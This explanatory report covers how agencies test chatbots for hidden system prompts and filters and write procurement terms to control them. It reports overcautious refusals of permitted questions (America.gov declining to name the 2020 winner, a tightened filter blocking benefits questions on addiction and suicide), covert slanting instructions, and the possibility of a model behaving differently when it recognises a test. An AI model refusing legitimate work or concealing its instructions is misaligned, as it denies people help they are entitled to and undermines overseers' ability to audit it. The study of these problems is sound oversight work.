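Some subject limits are still reasonable. A county chatbot should not endorse candidates, and perhaps should not predict who will win. A narrow instruction can set these limits without blocking the 2020 fraud question. The county could tell the chatbot not to recommend candidates or give opinions on policy, but to state certified results, court rulings and official findings with a link to the source. It could then test whether the chatbot follows the instruction.

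Publishing a rule does not make answers more accurate. China's refusal thresholds are public, and a model can meet them by withholding true information. Publication does let outsiders see which subjects officials have restricted and object, although objecting to some restrictions is unsafe in China. Each company also compiles its own question banks, so the standard does not show exactly which questions a given model must refuse.

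America.gov's chatbot refused to say who won the 2020 election and classified the question as political, but users could not see the rule it was applying or find out who had made that decision or when. If GSA published the site's instructions with a dated record of changes, reporters could tell whether officials had restricted the subject or the models had misapplied an existing rule. GSA could also disclose how it divides questions between Gemini and Grok, because one may answer a question that the other refuses under the same instruction.

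## Can outside testing reveal hidden instructions or filters?

Outside testers can often show that a chatbot's answers are uneven or have changed, and can sometimes work out which part of the system is responsible. Discovering the contents of a hidden instruction is much harder. Without a vendor's help, most agencies can run only black-box tests, which use a system's inputs and outputs alone. Testers can ask paired questions, repeat a fixed set of questions over time, or ask one model the same questions through different products.

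### Paired questions

For a paired test, the county would write two requests that differ only in political side, such as one to argue for photo identification at the polls and one to argue against it. It would enter each in a new conversation so that neither could affect the other. A grader would compare the two answers for depth, evidence and willingness to help, and the county would average the results over many topics.

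A consistent difference in how a product answers questions about two sides shows a slant, but training, the system prompt or a filter could each have caused it. An identical stock refusal for one side suggests a filter or a narrow instruction more than training, because trained refusals usually vary in wording. The difference may also come from uneven questions, for example if one side has better published evidence or one request uses harsher language.

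Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applies this design to 150 topics, mostly from US politics, and nine types of task, including persuasive essays and funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the resulting 1,350 pairs. The main score is the share of pairs in which a model helped both sides about equally well.

| Model | System prompt used in the test | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
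| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

Anthropic used system prompts where companies had published them, so some models in the table ran with their usual instructions and others with none. The five-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 might therefore come partly from Claude's prompt.

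A Claude model also graded Claude's answers. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the even-handedness ratings, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. However, two models can agree because they miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

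Anthropic has repeated the evaluation on newer models. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Neither model had a system prompt, so the improvement probably came from training.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias, by checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering a personal political opinion, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, while the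 GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than these older models. Charged liberal questions produced more biased answers than charged conservative questions did.

That asymmetry is hard to interpret because the five versions are not always the same question. On young motherhood, the neutral question is whether young mothers are happy, while the charged conservative one is why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. Even a perfectly neutral model would answer these two questions differently.

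OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 200 were political, almost 2% of political answers could be biased and the estimate would still be correct. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to the evaluation but gives no newer scores.

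Neither company's main score measures accuracy. A model that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against the claim of widespread fraud in the 2020 election could score well on Anthropic's test, although one of the essays would mislead its readers.

How testers write their questions can also create an apparent slant. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared questions made by inserting a topic into a fixed sentence with questions a language model wrote to resemble real ones. The two sets gave systematically different estimates of the same model's political position. Three people and three language models also ranked questions by how likely a real user was to have typed them. The people ranked the fixed-sentence questions first 25% of the time and the models 16% of the time, so the models were better at spotting them as artificial. The study did not test whether a model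 changes its answers when it recognises a test. If it does, a formulaic test could miss the behaviour that residents encounter.

### Repeating the same questions over time

To detect a change, the county would ask the same list of questions at regular intervals through the same product, with the same account settings. It would save every answer with the date and any version name the product displays. A sudden shift in the answers without a new model suggests a change in the system prompt, a filter or the routing of messages between models.

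A chatbot's answers may also change for reasons other than hidden instructions or filters. A vendor may replace the model without changing its name, or alter a setting such as thinking time. If the chatbot searches the web, somebody may have edited a page it reads. Random variation can also make two batches of answers look different.

In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) used a statistical test to distinguish real ideological changes from random variation. Levin and colleagues had designed the test to determine whether a chatbot was using a particular system prompt, such as a stolen one.

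The tester asks the same five open questions several times before and after a possible change. A program converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It averages the embeddings of each batch, which gives μ₁ and μ₂, and calculates how similar the two averages are:

s = (μ₁ · μ₂) ÷ (|μ₁| × |μ₂|)

If s is 1, the two averages point in exactly the same direction. Random variation will usually lower s a little. To find out how much, the program mixes the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two batches and calculates s again. It repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which s is at least as low as in the real comparison. If that happens in 20 of 1,000 splits, p is 0.02. Kröger and Barkett counted any p below 0.05 as a change.

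The researchers simulated the changes themselves. In the religious experiment, they added one of 20 worldviews to a neutral system prompt. In the political experiment, they added text that made the model sympathetic to a conspiracy theory or scandal, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landing, and instructed it not to mention this. The test questions covered general subjects such as education and inequality. In the last experiment, they rewrote xAI's published Grok 4 prompt to favour conservative Christian views.

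| Added slant | Model | Changed prompts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Political | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Political | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Political | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conservative Christian | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

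The test detected nearly every change, including slants that a reader could easily miss. In one example about abortion, a model with a hidden religious instruction never mentioned faith. It wrote about supporting mothers and making abortion rarer, which looks reasonable until a reader compares it with the neutral answer.

But these results do not show that the test can distinguish ideological edits from harmless ones. The false-alarm column covers only unchanged prompts, as Kröger and Barkett did not test harmless edits such as a request for shorter answers. They acknowledge that the method is very sensitive, and Levin and colleagues found that it could detect even typing errors in a system prompt. An alarm therefore means that something has changed, and people still have to read the answers to find out whether the change matters.

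The Grok result is also narrower than the count of 37 detections suggests, because all of them involved the same rewritten prompt. The test needs answers from before the change, so it would miss a slant that was present when the chatbot launched.

Regular monitoring also produces false alarms. With a 5% significance threshold, a county that tested an unchanged chatbot every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). The county should use a stricter threshold or repeat the test with new answers before it accuses anyone.

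### How many questions a test needs

Suppose the county suspects that a new version of its chatbot refuses more questions than the old one. It wants to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, and to have an 80% chance of detecting it if it is real (80% power). It also wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With p₁ = 0.05, p₂ = 0.10 and their average p̄ = 0.075, a standard formula gives the number of questions for each version:

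n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n = [0.730 + 0.312]² ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 435

The county therefore needs about 435 independent questions for each version. Detecting a smaller change takes far more, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A rise from 5% to 6% would take about 8,160 questions for each version to detect.

Asking one question 435 times would not do. It would show very precisely how often the chatbot refuses that question, but almost nothing about other questions. Asking 87 questions five times each also gives 435 answers, but answers to the same question tend to agree. Let m be the number of repeats and ρ the correlation between answers to the same question, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Then

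effective number of answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.8, the 435 answers provide about as much information as 104 independent ones (435 ÷ 4.2). Variations on a topic raise a similar problem. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs cover only 150 topics, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,350 pairs on separate topics would.

The county can save effort by asking both versions the same questions and counting the outcomes that change. If the new version refused everything the old one did, plus another 5% of the questions, about 155 questions would be enough. If the refusals in the two versions were unrelated, the county would need about 437. The county cannot know in advance which case applies, so 435 is a sensible number to plan for.

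### The same questions through different products

The county can look for a cause by asking the same questions of the consumer product, the API without a system prompt and, if the model is open-weight, a downloaded copy. It should run these tests on the same day, with web search off if possible.

| Consumer product | API | Downloaded weights | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Answers | Answers | The consumer product's prompt or filter |
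| Refuses | Refuses | Answers | A hosted filter, or text the developer inserts |
| Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Training |

These are only likely causes. The consumer product may use a different model version or draw on the user's earlier conversations. An API provider may run a compressed version of the model. One filter can also have different effects in different products. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's apps switched to another model when the filter was triggered, while the API refused. A tester of Fable 5 could have wrongly concluded that only the API had a filter.

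A developer can make a cleaner comparison than outside testers can because it can switch off one layer at a time. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its production filters, first with no system prompt and then with a nearly final version of the claude.ai prompt.

| Test | No system prompt | claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
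| Conversations on suicide and self-harm handled appropriately | 60% | 94% |
| Conversations on election misuse handled appropriately | 90% | 88% |

The prompt had a large effect on conversations about suicide and self-harm, but no clear effect on those about election misuse, where the difference was within the margin of error. An outsider who ran the same questions could not turn off the filters, so the results would combine the effects of the filters and the prompt.

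### DeepSeek's app and its downloaded weights

DeepSeek suits this kind of comparison because anyone can download its models. In January 2025, the magazine WIRED compared DeepSeek's own app with copies of its R1 model that ran elsewhere. When a reporter asked the app how China treats journalists who cover sensitive subjects, it began a detailed answer, then deleted it and offered to discuss mathematics and coding. The other copies did not erase their answers, which suggests that the app has an output filter.

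The downloaded R1 model also censored some political topics, even without DeepSeek's hosted filters. In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected politically sensitive questions that R1 refused and other models answered, and concluded that choices made in training had probably shaped the refusals.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI models, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models in the comparison. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, so its result reflects what DeepSeek trained into them and does not measure the filters on DeepSeek's app. For an agency that plans to run the weights on its own servers, CAISI's test is more relevant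 than a test of the app.

The 36% refusal rate that Pan and Xu reported for DeepSeek therefore does not by itself show how much came from filters and how much from training. To separate the two, a tester must also download the right model. DeepSeek made several smaller models that carry the R1 name by taking other companies' Chinese or American models and training them further on R1's answers.

### The election tests of 2024 and 2026

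Companies have twice objected that people testing chatbots' answers about elections used the API and so missed safeguards in the consumer product. In January 2024, election officials and AI researchers met at Columbia University and put voters' questions to five models through their APIs. The group rated more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful (Burke, 2024, *‘The chatbots are not ready for primetime’*). Four of the five models wrongly answered that voters in Nevada could not register in the last weeks before an election. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* adds that Claude called allegations of fraud in Georgia in 2020 "a complex political issue", although several official reviews had upheld the result.

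When the results came out in February, a spokesman for Meta called them "meaningless" because people do not normally use a chatbot this way. He pointed to a guide for companies that build on Meta's model but was not sure whether it covered elections. His objection is reasonable if the test is meant to describe Meta's consumer product, but not if it is meant to describe what deployers, such as a county that builds on an API, receive.

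The same dispute returned in November 2026 over the test of seven chatbots mentioned in the previous section. Dewey Square Group had run the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), the project had collected 151,872 answers about 63 races by late October. It also found significant gaps between answers to questions in English and in Spanish.

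Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports an overall error rate of 13.9% in its October results on voting logistics. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors.

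Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (API), as McQue reported. This explanation is plausible. On claude.ai, Anthropic shows people who ask about voting a banner that links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter guide. In the company's tests, two Claude models with web search available used it for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. OpenAI has connected ChatGPT to voting information that the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with election officials. A test through an API could miss the banner, the web searches and ChatGPT's added voting information.

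The testers replied that they had obtained comparable results on Claude's web interface. If so, missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. The strength of this reply depends on how many questions they repeated there. They would need about 466 independent questions on each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from one error in three answers to one in four. The clearest evidence would be a side-by-side comparison of both interfaces' answers to the same questions, asked on the same day.

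Testing only the consumer product, as ISD did for its 2,400 answers, avoids the companies' objection. The results describe what ordinary users see, but testers cannot tell from them whether an error came from the model, its instructions or a search result. An agency that builds its own chatbot should test through the API to choose a model, then test the finished product before residents use it.

Timoneda found that answers can also vary with what a user has revealed, so testers should start with fresh accounts, then repeat some questions with accounts that have a history.

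### What tests cannot settle

Tests cannot establish intent, because different causes can produce the same answers. If a chatbot starts refusing questions about one candidate, an employee may have ordered the refusals, or a filter may have reacted to a common word in the candidate's name.

Tests also reveal little about subjects that nobody thought to include. The hidden limits that Anthropic placed on Fable 5's answers about AI development would have affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. A random sample of 435 requests from that traffic would have had only a 12% chance of including an affected request.

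A test also cannot prove that a vendor is using the prompt it has published. A tester could run the published prompt through the API and compare the answers with those of the consumer product, using Levin and colleagues' method. If the answers differed, the published prompt might be out of date, but extra tools, memory or a filter could also explain the difference. Even if the test found no difference, the live prompt might contain an unpublished instruction that the questions did not trigger.

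### Logs, version identifiers and confidential inspection

Better records would answer many of these questions. For each reply, a log could store the time, the model and prompt versions, any filter that fired, any documents the model read, and whether a second model wrote the reply. Such a log would have shown whether America.gov's refusals came from Gemini, Grok or a filter. The vendor can keep these details without storing residents' questions, which may be private.

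A version identifier can show that a system prompt has changed without revealing its text. A vendor can create one by running the prompt through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if even one comma does. If the vendor attaches the code to every reply, the county can tell when the prompt changed and repeat its tests that day. The code does not show what changed, and a dishonest vendor could keep sending the old code.

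Someone has to read the prompt and the filter rules to know what they contain. A reviewer who has agreed to keep them confidential can look for instructions on subjects that no tester would have guessed. The reviewer can also measure the effect of a suspicious line directly by asking the same questions with and without it. Records of who requested a change, who approved it and why are the best available evidence of intent, though they may be incomplete. An agency's contract determines whether it can obtain any of this access or information.

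An inspection covers only the text the vendor provides that day. The reviewer should therefore calculate its hash independently and compare it with the hashes in the county's logs. A mismatch would show that the vendor had supplied the wrong text or changed the prompt. A match would be good evidence that residents had received answers under the inspected prompt, as long as the vendor's system generates the logged hashes automatically from the live text and the reviewer has checked that it does.

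## What can agencies require of vendors, and enforce?

Under its contracts, a US federal agency can ask a vendor for its system prompts, test the finished product with its own questions and stop using a model that fails. Three recent documents set out what those contracts should contain: a White House memorandum, an Energy Department clause, and a clause for purchases through the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government. An agency has much less power over a developer that has not signed the contract, or over a change that the vendor does not recognise as harmful.

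### What the White House memorandum requires

Executive Order 14319 left its detailed terms to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers large language models that federal agencies buy for any use. Since 11 December 2025, agencies have had to include terms on two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, in every new solicitation or order. They should add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable, and before extending them at the latest. They also had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate either principle.

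An agency must request four items from the vendor:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

Large developers usually publish most of this already, so a vendor could meet the minimum without disclosing a word of its system prompt.

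OMB lets an agency ask vendors for more documentation if the planned use justifies it, and suggests that chatbots for the public may need it. The table lists the optional items that matter most for prompts and filters.

| The agency may request | It would still not know |
|---|---|
| System-level prompts that guide how the model answers users | How reliably the model follows them |
| The types of output that moderation and safety filters restrict | The filters' rules, thresholds and error rates |
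| Results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations | How the model handles the agency's questions |
| Prompts, classifiers, fine-tuning and filters that a reseller or integrator has added | What the developer had already added |

OMB was right to single out system prompt instructions on what to do when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. Such an instruction could determine whether a chatbot treats the question of fraud in the 2020 election as settled or as a matter of opinion.

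OMB asks for less information about filters. A vendor has to name the types of output it restricts, but does not have to provide the filter or explain how it selects what to block. If a vendor truthfully said that it restricts content about illegal drugs, the agency still would not know whether the filter also blocks someone who asks if addiction treatment affects a disability claim. To find out, the agency would need the filter's error rates on similar questions or would have to run its own tests of the product.

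The vendor supplies the optional bias evaluations and has a commercial reason to choose topics, graders and settings that make its product look good. Anthropic's test of even-handedness, for example, used a Claude model to grade Claude. OMB also asks for the method, so a careful agency can recognise a weak test. But the agency can't tell how many tests with worse results the vendor left out.

OMB also lists controls that a vendor might offer, such as custom instructions that the agency can write. These are "additive" to the vendor's own prompt, so they would supplement the vendor's instructions without replacing them.

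### Materiality, exclusions and resellers

A vendor has little reason to answer difficult requests unless refusing has consequences. OMB therefore tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". A requirement is material if it is important enough that a vendor can lose its payment or the contract for breaching it. The label is meant to help an agency end a contract for default when a vendor refuses to correct a breach.

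Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, which can make a company that knowingly submits a false claim for federal money pay three times the government's loss. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a requirement is not material merely because the government labels it so. If the government knows about a violation and still pays in full, the Court considers that strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that discovers an undisclosed instruction and keeps paying could therefore weaken its case.

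The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. It applies to the military departments' ordinary administrative systems, so it would normally cover a chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about pay. Agencies do not have to apply the terms to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, but they should check those models against the principles before using them.

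Resellers are a more common obstacle. OMB acknowledges that agencies often buy models through intermediaries, and that what they can learn then depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate. A reseller can disclose its own prompt and filters, but not a developer's prompt that it has never seen. The agency has the most leverage before it signs the contract. OMB allows it to consider disclosures when comparing offers if the solicitation lists them as a factor, so a reseller whose developer discloses more could win the contract.

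The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Trump's order would still require the two principles in new contracts, and the expiry alone would not end the terms of signed contracts. But agencies would no longer have a common list of what to request.

### The Energy Department's version

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, makes mandatory many of the measures that OMB left optional. The attached clause makes compliance a condition of payment and binds subcontractors at every level. It also defines neutrality more even-handedly than Trump's order does. The system's default answers may not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user asks for a particular perspective.

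On request, a contractor must provide "information sufficient to describe" the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour. A vendor could argue that a summary is sufficient, but a summary might omit an important line, so an agency that wants the full text should ask for it.

The contractor must also give written notice before making material changes to the model's architecture, training data sources, safety policies or moderation settings, if those changes are reasonably likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety. This lets the department test the changes before residents or staff notice a problem. But the list does not mention system prompts. A prompt edit might count as a change to a safety policy, though a vendor could dispute that for an edit like Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump.

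The clause only partly addresses the problem of vendors evaluating themselves. The contractor must test for bias and recheck its compliance every year, and give the department summaries on request. The department has some say over the questions, but the clause describes the test suites as contractor-provided, government-approved and government-defined, so it is unclear who writes them. The letter separately calls for independent testing and tells officers to set minimum accuracy thresholds in their solicitations. Those thresholds matter because the clause contains no figure.

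If the contractor breaks the clause, the department can send a written notice with a deadline for fixing the fault at no extra cost. If the contractor misses that deadline, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract.

The letter covers only purchases in which AI is a predominant function. For now, it also excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department cited the difficulty of applying the policy to research and promised further guidance.

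### GSA's attempt to ban refusals

GSA's clause, 552.239-7001, can reach many more purchases because other agencies buy through GSA's contracts. GSA published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026, two days after Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk. The draft would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

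GSA added that this ban did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, which left prompts and filters as the main targets. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) similarly said that the draft would affect refusals by filters and other guardrails beyond what the law requires. A vendor whose model was trained to refuse could have kept it unchanged, while a vendor that used a separate filter might have had to switch it off. The draft would therefore have favoured refusals trained into the model, which are the hardest for an agency to inspect or adjust.

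The ban could have helped an agency like the CDC, whose staff had legitimate questions that a commercial model refused. But it did not distinguish a filter that wrongly blocks a question about measles from one that correctly blocks instructions for spreading the disease, because both would have been discretionary unless a law required the refusal.

GSA dropped the ban and the "any lawful" licence in its second draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the new licence covered only the purposes defined in the contract. They also show that GSA made the neutrality rules stricter. The March draft required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system followed the principles, while the June draft required them to "ensure" it.

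The June draft also listed the selection of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents, system prompts and other configuration choices as ways a vendor might introduce ideological content. A vendor therefore could not have defended a slanted chatbot by showing that the underlying model was neutral. The draft restricted what a system prompt could do but did not require vendors to publish it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that the documentation duties had an exception for trade secrets, which a vendor might have used to withhold a prompt.

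Contractors objected to being responsible for models they did not control. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major concerns, including about the neutrality principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, said the duties that the draft passed on to open-weight developers were unworkable (PSC, 2026). The objection was fair, because a developer that posts its weights online may not know that a federal contractor is using them.

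### What the final clause requires

At the end of September, GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which takes effect without waiting for formal rulemaking. GSA's purchasing staff must follow a deviation in place of the corresponding text in the agency's regulations. The clause took effect on 19 October, although contracting officers could use it earlier.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
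|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | "Ensure" truthfulness and neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" towards accurate, objective answers |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's share of decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

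Under GSA's new clause, a contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. The word "configure" can still cover a system prompt, but only as part of the general duty of reasonable efforts. Neither Will's report nor other published accounts of the final clause mention that the ban on refusals has returned.

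The weaker duty is more realistic, since no developer can guarantee that a language model will always be truthful, but it is also harder to enforce. Under the June wording, an agency could have cited a series of false answers as evidence of a breach. Under the final wording, the vendor can reply that it made reasonable efforts and the model still failed. The agency would then have to show that the vendor had been careless, for example by ignoring earlier reports of the same error.

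GSA partly made up for this by broadening the right to suspend use of a model. An agency that can stop using a model "at any time" does not have to prove a breach first, so suspension is the easiest remedy to use. However, it recovers no money and leaves the agency without the service.

GSA also kept the government's right to run automated tests of the product. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the tests can cover the system as the vendor has configured it for government users, and the contractor must make "best efforts" to provide tools for running them. Testing the configured system avoids the dispute over whether a test through an API represents the real product. GSA's March proposal would have required vendors to provide the tools, without the "best efforts" qualification.

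The government may test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who supports tests for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology considers the final clause much less harmful than the drafts, but warns that an official could still use it to "force the hand of a vendor". Both concerns are reasonable, particularly because an agency can suspend a model without proving that it failed a fair test.

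GSA still lets agencies request documents and testing methods related to the principles, and the OMB memorandum still requires contract terms about them. An agency that buys through GSA may therefore have to add its own neutrality term to the order.

### What counts as a change

A contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, makes answers less truthful or worsens the system's performance. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects. As Zava points out, the seven days start when the contractor identifies such a change. If a contractor alters a prompt on 1 June and recognises the damage on 20 June, it has until 27 June to send the notice.

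A vendor clearly has to give notice when it weakens a guardrail, but the requirement is less clear when it strengthens one. If a stricter filter starts to block legitimate questions, the vendor would have to give notice only if it accepted that the system now performed worse. A vendor might see a filter as broad as the one Anthropic first used for Fable 5 as a safety improvement and send no notice.

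When a contractor replaces a model, it must also make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 days if it is minor. Zava advises buyers to have their own tests ready, because the overlap period is of little use without them. If another company controls the old model's retirement, the contractor need only pass on the news within five business days and do its best to arrange access. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an integrator could not have extended that deadline for an agency.

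The clause also requires a record of how a system produced its answers, including which model handled a request and which sources it consulted, as far as the system performs and records these functions. Zava's summary of the requirement does not mention the system prompt version or which filter was triggered, so an agency should ask for both separately.

The prime contractor, the company that signs with the government, remains responsible for all this. According to an October alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours and take care in choosing its subcontractors. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor cannot use its standard terms to forbid the government's tests. GSA now defines a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data. This definition excludes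 a developer that only posts model weights online, so there may be no one who is required to explain how that developer trained the model.

### Enforcement since October 2026

GSA planned to add the clause in a 6 November update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies can order from. Officers can also choose to add it to existing contracts. The formal rulemaking is still to come and will include another round of public comment.

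As of early December 2026, there was no public record of an agency suspending a model or ending a contract under the GSA clause, the OMB memorandum or the Energy Department's terms. Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology had a different basis. It came before GSA published its first draft of the clause and was unrelated to inaccurate or partisan answers.

It is too early to tell whether vendors are complying or whether agencies are checking. The GSA clause had been in force for less than seven weeks, and an agency can suspend a model without announcing it. These terms also bind contractors, not officials, so no vendor broke a contract if a government employee wrote the instruction that made America.gov refuse to name the winner of the 2020 election.

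The European Union has stronger powers over developers because it regulates them directly, whether or not a public body has bought anything. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are insufficient to assess compliance, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for withholding information or access. A US agency has no similar power over a developer it has no contract with. The AI Office checks whether developers meet their duties under the Act, such as those on documentation, copyright and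 systemic risk, but not whether one agency's chatbot gives correct answers. A European city buying a chatbot would therefore still need its own tests and contract terms.

### Buying a benefits chatbot

Suppose a federal agency wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about disability benefits. It plans to place a $2 million order with an integrator, which will build the chatbot on another company's model. The figures below are invented.

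The agency starts by requesting OMB's four items. Because the chatbot will serve the public, it also asks for the system prompts, the types of output that filters restrict, and any changes the integrator has made. The integrator provides its own prompt, but the developer provides only a system card and a list of restricted categories. The agency can still choose another bidder at this point. If it signs with this one, it will not know what the developer adds to each request.

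The next step is a baseline test of the finished product. Agency staff write 500 questions that the chatbot should answer, along with an answer key based on the benefit rules. They include questions in Spanish and questions about addiction, injury and suicide, which are ordinary topics in disability claims but might trigger a filter. The chatbot gets 450 right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer 30. These results could be misleading if the key contains errors, if real applicants phrase their questions differently, or if the integrator sees the questions and tunes the product to them. The agency should therefore keep the questions private and add some from real enquiries, with personal details removed.

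The agency then writes the results into the order. At least 88% of answers must be right, no more than 5% may be wrong, and the chatbot may decline no more than 8% of the questions. The order makes these limits material to payment. It requires a version code on every reply and notice before any change to a model, prompt or filter, including changes the vendor considers improvements. It gives the integrator ten days to fix a failure. Without these terms, the agency would have to argue over whether the integrator had made "reasonable efforts". But the developer has not signed the order, so the integrator may be promising notice of changes it will not hear about.

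On 3 May, the developer tightens its filter for drugs and self-harm. It considers this a safety improvement and does not tell the integrator. The integrator's prompt has not changed, so its version code stays the same and the agency receives no notice.

The agency finds the problem on 1 June, when it repeats its test as it does every month:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 450 (90%) | 20 (4%) | 30 (6%) |
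| 1 June | 415 (83%) | 20 (4%) | 65 (13%) |
| Limit in the order | At least 88% | At most 5% | At most 8% |

The chatbot makes no more errors than before, but it now declines more than twice as many questions. A test that counted only wrong answers would have missed this change. Most of the new refusals concern addiction and suicide, which suggests that a filter is causing them. If the chatbot receives 200 questions a day and the test is representative, it declined about 14 more each day, or about 400 in the 29 days before the test. Weekly testing would have found the fault sooner but cost more.

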